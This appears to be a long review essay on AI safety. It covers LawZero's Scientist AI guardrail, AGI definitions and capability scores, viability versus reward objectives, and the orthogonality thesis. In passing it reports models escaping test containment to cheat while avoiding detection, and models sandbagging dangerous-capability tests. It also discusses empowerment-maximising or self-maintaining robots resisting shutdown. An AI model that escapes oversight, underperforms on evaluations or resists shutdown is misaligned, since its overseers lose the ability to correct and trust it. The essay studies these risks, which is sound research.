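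The system could still predict those consequences, so it could serve as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the system puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, it estimates a 30% chance that doing so would lead to harm, and compares this with the chance of harm if it gives no answer. If that chance were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm about 42 times, from 1:99 to 3:7, and the surrounding software would withhold the prediction. The same check could block harmful actions that another AI system proposed.

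### What the safety argument proves

Training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on how likely this is. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the danger of every step in a long plot. In simplified notation, their main result is

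$$P(\text{dangerous})\leq C\times R$$

where:

- $P(\text{dangerous})$ is the probability that training has produced a predictor that would be dangerous even with its guardrail;
- $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others;
- $C$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous at every level of error, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

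The inequality is nearly trivial, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. The rarity of dangerous predictors alone would not be reassuring, since accurate predictors are also rare among untrained networks and training still finds them. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare predictors with the same training error. Training favours accuracy, but under consequence invariance it does not directly favour dangerous predictors over others that are equally accurate. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident if a feature that makes a predictor easier to train also makes it dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, and notes that the paper proposes experiments to test them.

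The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The data may also not reveal every hazard. If nothing in the data suggests that a substance is poisonous, an honest predictor will rate it as safe.

### Whether prediction needs chosen experiments

Gwern objects that a system that can act will learn better than one that can't, because it can decide which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adapts to its early results, for example, can often reach a conclusion with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argued that predicting the physical world well may involve redesigning an experiment halfway through.

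Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could choose experiments by calculating how much each would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment with a 50% chance of a positive result under either theory would not help tell which is true. If the chance is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, the experiment would remove, on average, about 0.53 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty. A system can make this calculation without preferring any particular result, and people can decide whether to run the experiment.

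But ranking experiments by what they would reveal is a way of ranking actions. The most informative experiment might be dangerous or involve tampering with the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues recognise both problems, and would use the guardrail to reject harmful experiments and exclude tampering from the options considered.

That reply addresses whether a predictor can help choose experiments, but not how quickly the work gets done. Gwern points out that if people account for half the time a process takes, automating everything else can at most double its speed. A laboratory that waited for human approval at every step could fall behind one that let an agent run the equipment.

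### Whether users will add goals

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a simple loop. The user's software would query the system about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and propose guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it. The guardrails would not help if someone obtained a copy of the system and removed them.

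The suggestion could also come from the system. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. A person would still have to accept the plan, but might do so if it was clearly better than the alternatives.

Gwern expects market pressure to favour agents because people want results more than advice. Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Both could be right, since a company might let agents do most of its work and still make its own strategic decisions. But a system can cause harm without running a company. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions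 of Scientist AI.

Most of the progress that LawZero announced in 2026 was in theory and funding. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but does not provide a complete algorithm. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, which is more modest than building a complete Scientist AI. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and controls on how a system operates. This use would be easier to adopt because no one would have to give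 up agents, but the agents would keep their own goals.

### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. The remaining abilities became ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total score of 100 means AGI.

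| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
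| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it learns from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

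Hendrycks and colleagues' scores show that GPT-5's abilities were uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The scores predate the models of 2026, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November 2026.

The total can hide such gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get 9 points for its speed. He doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to averaging the domains. Multiplying the scores instead, so that a zero in any domain made the total zero, seems too harsh, because a person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories and still be highly intelligent. The individual scores are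 more useful than either total because they show what a system lacks.

Tests designed for humans may not measure the same abilities in machines. A person who can explain a story has usually understood it, but a machine might have learned to produce good explanations in some other way. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She suggests adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals, whose minds also differ from those of human adults.

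### Economic definitions and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI*. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term transformative AI, which would arrive when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, without employers realising that they were AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition, which concerns human-level AI, from such economic ones. A system could score 100 on their tests and still replace few workers because it was too expensive or the law required a person. Another could do most paid work despite a poor memory, if companies organised the work around its weaknesses.

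An economic definition can also affect a company's incentives. Fletcher and Khan describe an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, revealed in leaked documents, under which ChatGPT had to generate $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. The declaration would limit Microsoft's rights to later technology. They point out that such a threshold may reward a company for delaying the declaration or being vague about its model's abilities. The threshold is also a poor warning of danger, since a model could become dangerous long before it became profitable.

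After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither specified a definition or a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had already proposed. The evidence was strong in some areas and missing in others. Astra had almost solved ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, and scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some older tests, such as Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. For instance, OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more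 capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

Some researchers would date AGI much earlier, and others think it has yet to arrive. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that the first large language models were already general, though not very capable, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. The two researchers can disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agree about everything it does.

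### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A total score is a poor guide to danger. A model that scores 57 might be able to help someone make a toxin when one that scores 80 can't, because the higher scorer's extra points came from music and vision. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that risk may rise steadily as particular abilities such as persuasion and hacking improve, with no definite moment when AGI arrives. This view leads naturally to capability thresholds, where a company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests for each one and strengthens its precautions when a model reaches a threshold.

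OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of safety work based on a list of capabilities. The April 2025 version set thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

Capability thresholds can be applied without knowing a model's goals. A model that cannot design a toxin will not do so, whatever its goals and whoever is using it, so the same test helps against both misuse and loss of control. But once a model can do serious harm, people also need to know how it tends to behave when it has the opportunity.

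A list of abilities leaves out what a system tends to do with them. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes autonomous agency and does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Two systems could earn the same marks for planning even if one planned only on request and the other began pursuing plans of its own. Tests of mathematics or memory would not show that Claude Mythos 5 often tried to escape Anthropic's test environment while Mythos 5.1 never did. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection. This took considerable skill, but the agents' skill does not explain why they did it.

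A model's disposition can also distort measurements of its ability. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test could score below the threshold despite being able to cross it. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model to do its best on similar tasks, but they would first have to suspect that it was holding back.

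## Whether staying viable is just another objective

Definitions that list capabilities leave out goals, whereas objective-based and viability-based definitions both depend on them. These last two may be the same definition in different words, as Ma and Narayanan suggested when they called survival a difficult, long-lasting goal. If they are right, the theory of agents that maximise reward already covers agents that maintain themselves. The dispute is about what is lost in rewriting "stay viable" as "maximise this number".

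### How to write survival as a reward

The quickest argument for translating viability into an objective is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that this works even for an agent that does nothing. By this standard, an animal that starves beside its food is as much a utility maximiser as one that keeps itself alive.

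A more informative argument starts from Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

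- completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
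- temporal indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor, which depends on that experience alone.

The first four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth, the reward can depend on the latest experience alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks can't be captured by a reward this simple. Suppose a robot should leave the light on in exactly one of two rooms, and it doesn't matter which. A reward based only on the present room won't work, because whether that room's light should be on depends on the other room, so the reward has to take account of both. Similarly, a reward for eating has to take account of how full the animal already is.

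Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, constructed such a reward. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and a set point, the ideal state, and define reward as the fall in that distance:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

where:

- $H$ is the animal's internal state, such as its energy level;
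- $K$ is the change that an outcome, such as a meal, makes to that state;
- $D$ is the drive, which in the simplest case is the plain distance from the set point.

Suppose the set point is 50 and the animal's level is 40. A meal of 10 brings the level to 50 and earns a reward of +10. A second identical meal takes it to 60 and earns −10, because the value of a meal depends on what the animal needs.

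Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps an animal closest to its set point over time, as long as the animal discounts future rewards. Without discounting, only the animal's start and end points would determine its total reward. An animal that went straight from 40 to 50 would earn 10. One that first fell to 0 would also earn 10 (−40 + 50), even if the fall nearly killed it. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, the direct path still earns 10, but the detour earns only 5 (−40 + 45).

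The theory also explains how animals can prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals regularly received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a signal. They learned to warm themselves up in response to the signal alone. A simple feedback system would have responded only after the temperature fell. Animals also don't have to come close to death to learn to avoid it. A simulated agent started 30 units from its set point with no information about which actions would help. It never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials, because small steps in the wrong direction had already reduced its reward.

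Engineers can also use reward to keep a robot inside its viability kernel while it does other work. *Safe Value Functions* proves that some finite penalty for failure will always achieve this if each action has one certain result. Suppose again that each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth. A robot that returns to its charger in time can earn 1 per step forever, worth 10 in total. If it stays out for a job that earns 20 at once, it stops for good three steps later. That delay shrinks the penalty to 0.729 of its full size, so any penalty above about 13.7 makes returning the better choice.

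### What the translation leaves out

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that aims at no goal, so describing a system as a utility maximiser does not explain its behaviour.

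*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a more demanding test: specify a utility function and see how well it predicts what the system does. The charger robot would do well on this test, because assuming that it was trying to stay charged would predict its movements much better than guessing at random. One oddity of the test is that a mouse that always avoids cheese can count as just as goal-directed towards cheese as one that always finds it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes definitions based on behaviour as too permissive without further conditions. Still, the predictive test makes "this system is trying to stay viable" a claim that evidence can count against.

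Some goals, such as those that limit risk, also violate Bowling and colleagues' axioms. Suppose the charger robot should earn as much as it can while keeping its chance of running out of energy at 10% or less. Job A earns 1 with no risk, and job B earns 5 with a 20% risk, so the robot should prefer A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works or stays on its charger, where it earns nothing at no risk. Its expected earnings are now 0.5 with job A and 2.5 with job B. Job B's risk has fallen to 10%, which is within the limit, so the robot should prefer B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

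A robot that put survival strictly first would violate continuity, because no reward could make up for even a tiny extra chance of stopping. This is consistent with the result about penalties, because that result doesn't involve chance. When actions carry risks, a robot with a finite penalty for stopping will trade some risk for reward. If the penalty is 100, it will accept a 1% chance of stopping in return for any reward above 1. Animals take risks to eat and to mate, so a finite penalty may describe them better than a strict priority.

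Reward maximisers don't automatically value survival either. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a relative of AIXI that knows exactly how its environment works. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, which implicitly gives death a value of 0. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent avoids certain death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it seeks death. For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.6 per step for ten steps expects a total of 6 if it stays alive. After the subtraction it expects −4, so it would do better to die at once. A viability-based definition starts from survival, whereas in this framework the value of survival depends on where the zero point of the reward scale is set.

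The translation also leaves out where the standard comes from. Bowling and colleagues apply their result both to an agent that pursues its own preferences and to one that pursues its designer's. The same axioms work in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. An engineer could give a toy robot the same reward as Keramati and Gutkin's hungry animal, with a number in its memory in place of blood glucose. Both would earn the same rewards for the same choices, but only the animal would die if it chose badly. In Page's terms, the animal's standard is constitutive, whereas the robot's is stipulated.

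Keramati and Gutkin's theory also supports the viability-based view. They point out that it is circular to explain behaviour by saying that animals seek reward if reward simply means whatever animals seek. They avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of physiological stability, which people can observe. Their equations translate viability into reward, so viability remains the basis of the explanation.

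Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the reward framework from within the field. They think researchers focus too much on environments and too little on agents, and treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. A program can in principle finish learning a board game, but an animal whose food keeps moving must always keep learning where to look. They therefore want researchers to study learning as endless adaptation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) replies that Abel and colleagues borrow the word "adaptation" without drawing on evolutionary research.

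An agent can keep trying to earn more reward without ever reaching a maximum, so endless learning counts more against the idea of a final solution than against reward. Abel and colleagues' doubts about reward itself are more relevant here. The completeness axiom requires an agent to compare any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, but some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice have no common scale. Abel and colleagues don't reject reward for this reason, but they want researchers to recognize the assumptions involved in using it.

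### Agents built to survive

Some proposals combine the two kinds of definition. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe an agent whose only objective is to survive. Its utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reward maximiser that has a "delusion box", a device for altering its observations before they reach it. The reward maximiser would use the box to set its reward permanently to the maximum. With nothing more to gain, it would only need to prevent its program from being replaced with one that used the box differently. They argue that, in a simplified case with only one possible replacement, the best reward maximiser would behave exactly like the survival agent.

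Not every objective turns into survival. An agent that seeks knowledge also has a reason to stay intact, but it would not pursue survival alone, because staying intact isn't enough to keep it learning and it would learn nothing from observations it invented.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent shows that survival is easy to state as an objective. But the agent preserves the exact text of its program, while an organism survives by constantly replacing its parts. The agent can also become too cautious to look after itself well. If it comes to believe that an action would briefly delete its program, it may never try that action again, and so never discover that the danger has passed.

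Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a value function intended to satisfy enactivists, who want an agent's values to come from the agent itself. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it goes on to perceive:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(S';A)$$

where:

- $s$ is the agent's current state, $A$ is its action, and $S'$ is what it perceives afterwards;
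- $I(S';A)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the perception reveals about the action;
- $p(a)$ is a set of probabilities for the possible actions, which the formula chooses to make the mutual information as large as possible.

A robot that can enter any of four rooms, all of which look different, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two of the rooms look identical to its sensors, it can distinguish only three outcomes, and its empowerment drops to about 1.58 bits. If someone switches it off, its empowerment is 0, even if its battery is full. Guckelsberger and Salge therefore treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability. An agent that maximises empowerment does not need an outside task, because it prefers states that keep its options open. They acknowledge that empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious. A designer still has to decide to build empowerment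 in, and the score depends on which actions and sensors the designer includes.

Empowerment is a value function designed to give a machine concerns of its own. It also gives the machine a reason to seek power, because it closely resembles what Turner and colleagues call power, an agent's average ability to earn reward. Their theorems show only that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal for many reward functions, whereas for an empowerment maximiser, avoiding shutdown is part of the objective. Guckelsberger and Salge expect a robot that maintained its empowerment to hinder anyone who tried to turn it off. A locked door also lowers empowerment, so a household robot of this kind would have a reason to collect keys.

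Another idea is to measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves convergent sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, without assuming any particular final goal. This avoids judging an agent by a goal it doesn't have. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes staples both need energy, so one can compare how well they obtain it.

A system that solved a very hard equation and then stopped would score badly on this measure, which seems wrong. The measure also makes instrumental convergence partly true by definition. A highly capable system that showed no interest in resources or self-preservation would be rated as not very intelligent, so it could not count as a counterexample. People would still need to find out whether capable systems seek power, but the definition would make that question harder to ask.

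### Whether every goal serves survival

In *There is only one goal*, Freestone argues instead that self-perpetuation is the one real goal and that everything else organisms do serves it. The Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds sugar to glowing bacteria that hide its silhouette from predators below. It would be strange to say that the bacteria stay alive in order to glow. Freestone expects AI to work the same way, because a paperclip maximiser that neglects its own survival won't survive to make paperclips.

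Freestone admits that this is partly a tautology. Things that fail to keep themselves going tend to disappear, but this explains which systems still exist, not what each is trying to do. A guided missile pursues its target very effectively and destroys itself on arrival. Missiles still exist because people keep making them. *Does robust agency require a self?* defends a milder claim, that an agent can act reliably in hostile surroundings only if it actively maintains a self distinct from them. On that view, an agent has to maintain itself to pursue its goals, which could be almost anything.

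The safety advice in Freestone's essay does not depend on the stronger claim. Freestone thinks people are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks they give it have no connection with its own survival and reproduction. Freestone makes an exception for a system that gains immense power while pursuing some doomed task and destroys humanity before it fails. That exception covers most of what worries Russell, whose cancer-curing machine does its damage while trying to cure cancer.

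### Which differences matter for safety

In most cases, a reward function can describe what a self-maintaining system does, so viability is close to being just another objective as an account of behaviour. The reward function still shows whether the target is bounded. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal loses reward if it overeats, while a laundry robot that gets a point per garment gains reward from every additional one. Whether the animal's case is called homeostasis or an objective with a limit makes no difference to safety.

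A homeostatic limit on consumption works only if the reward reflects the system's real need. To model binge eating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for tasty food that did not depend on hunger, and their simulated animal settled above its set point. The bonus misspecified the objective, even though the system was homeostatic. Even a correct limit on consumption does not necessarily limit how much security a system seeks.

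The reward function does not show who can change the target. An owner could change a robot's target battery level from 80% to 50%, but no change to its goals would let it run on an empty battery. Even an assigned target may be hard to control, because an agent trained to maximise a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns. The agent that ignored chests to collect keys is an example.

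When survival conflicts with an instruction, the outcome depends on how the system weighs the two. If a robot gains 150 by obeying an order that will drain its battery and loses 100 by stopping, it will obey, but it will refuse if the loss is 200. With an assigned objective, the designer can choose these numbers. A designer might want obedience to a shutdown order to outweigh everything else, at any odds. That would violate continuity, just as a strict priority on survival does, so no single reward could express it exactly. A very large reward for obeying would come close, but it would also give the robot a reason to provoke people into ordering a shutdown.

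If the standard is constitutive, the designer cannot simply reduce the penalty for stopping, because the system depends on continuing to run. The system could still be obedient, since the salmon also maintains itself and yet behaves in a way that leads to its death. But the salmon evolved with something besides self-maintenance, and the designer of a self-maintaining machine would have to build in something besides self-maintenance too.

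## Whether the argument for catastrophic risk depends on the definition

A designer who can choose a machine's goals freely can also choose badly, and the best-known argument that AI might wipe out humanity relies on this freedom. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
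2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom, who named it, wrote that "more or less" any level of intelligence could be combined with "more or less" any goal, which leaves room for exceptions such as the goal of becoming less intelligent. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a suitable reading, but that "intelligence" then means different things in the two premises, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake occurs if we infer that no feathers are dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark, since "light" first means "not heavy" and then means "pale".

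### Two meanings of one word

The first premise concerns what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, and people can reflect on their goals. The second premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that is already fixed. Objective-based definitions describe this kind of intelligence.

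Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to question whether it was worth doing, and a machine that outperformed people at everything should be able to question its goal too. The first premise becomes doubtful if both concern instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its need for electricity. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine with the general's breadth of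 view would be unable to question its own goal.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. Those who warn of existential risk expect such a program to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, to realise that it can't win while it is switched off, and to conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first set of thoughts but not the second.

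They do not conclude that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Every aspect of intelligence he can think of would serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind.

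He answers the Go example by distinguishing a machine's ability to consider a thought from its ability to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether promises matter. But greater intelligence makes a machine less able to reach some conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine would reject the claim that it is because it reasons well.

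One could object that "better" should not mean this. Häggström replies that the machine could understand other standards without caring about them. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still prefer to win at Go.

The same reasoning explains why he expects such a machine to keep its goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, which switching would normally reduce. The machine can therefore reflect on its goal without finding a reason to change it.

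Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions whether an agent has to judge a change of goal by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because by the time the agent fails to pursue the goal, it no longer has it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she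 no longer wants a blue wall. A critic replied that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can't get one without pressing it.

The critic is right if Marian cares about how the wall turns out. An agent that treated a goal as binding only while it had the goal could let it lapse. Häggström's maximiser is like the Marian who cares about the wall, because it cares about all future paperclips, including those that would exist only if it kept its goal. Developers might build agents that could let their goals lapse, but losing a goal would not make an agent safe unless a harmless one replaced it.

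### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström admits that his reply is weaker if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is correct. For realism to stop the paperclip maximiser, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover these truths, and discovering them would have to make it act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it holds, but if it does, a superintelligence could not keep just any goal, and his argument that it would keep its goal assumes part of what he is defending.

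Even a morally perfect machine would not guarantee human survival. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, such a machine might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever could feel the most pleasure. Bostrom discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the machine uses the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

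*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that moral truths offer even less protection than this. It cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung argues that these views together don't ensure that a superintelligence would be moral, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose an ethics professor writes excellent papers on why murder is wrong but feels no reluctance to commit it. A strong internalist would say that she doesn't sincerely judge murder to be wrong, but she could still kill someone, and a machine that wrote equally good papers could be just as dangerous.

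### Which steps hold up

Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's two definitions differ and that skill at Go alone threatens nobody. They are probably right that a machine able to outmanoeuvre people would understand promises and moral arguments, since it would have to predict people who care about them. Their argument fails at the next step, because being able to question a goal is not a reason to give it up. Häggström and Dung are right about this, so people can use the objective-based definition in both premises without contradiction.

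Häggström's confidence that the machine would keep its goal is harder to justify. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't conclude that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is correct, but it makes the goal stable by definition and leaves open whether training produces machines with a single fixed final goal. Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence so far, and they often revise what they live for. Häggström suggests that they do so partly because they are confused about what they want, but a machine that learned from human text might be confused in similar ways.

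The orthogonality thesis is also too weak to support the argument by itself. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the size of the risk depends on which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people of defending a claim about possibility and then relying on one about likelihood. Developers influence which combinations are likely, for example by training systems to be helpful. Tarsney draws a more modest conclusion from the thesis, that building a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

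### The thesis under other definitions

Dung thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities. He finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some video-game agents, for instance, learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

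Definitions based on adaptation or viability suggest places to look for such a connection between abilities and goals.

| Intelligence as | Which goals can go with it | How danger can still arise |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving objectives | Almost any | The system pursues a harmful goal skilfully |
| Adapting with limited knowledge and resources | Perhaps any at first, but experience may change them | A harmless goal drifts into a harmful one |
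| Staying viable | Those the system can pursue while keeping itself going | The system competes with people for what it needs |
| Understanding without goals | None needed | Someone builds an agent around the system |
| A list of capabilities | The definition does not specify | A dangerous ability goes with a bad disposition |

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to accept under the first definition, which measures success at achieving goals, whatever they are. Under the third definition, a system that had to maintain itself could not pursue immediate self-destruction for long. But ruling out some goals is reassuring only if those are the dangerous ones, and a self-maintaining system could still pursue its own survival at people's expense.

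Häggström describes a middle position that fits the second and third definitions. If a system's goals change over time, they follow a path through the set of all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that this path could end almost anywhere, while the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that it could end only at the objectively right goal. In the middle position, there might be a limited number of end points, some good for people and some bad. Safety researchers would then need to find starting goals that lead to the good ones.

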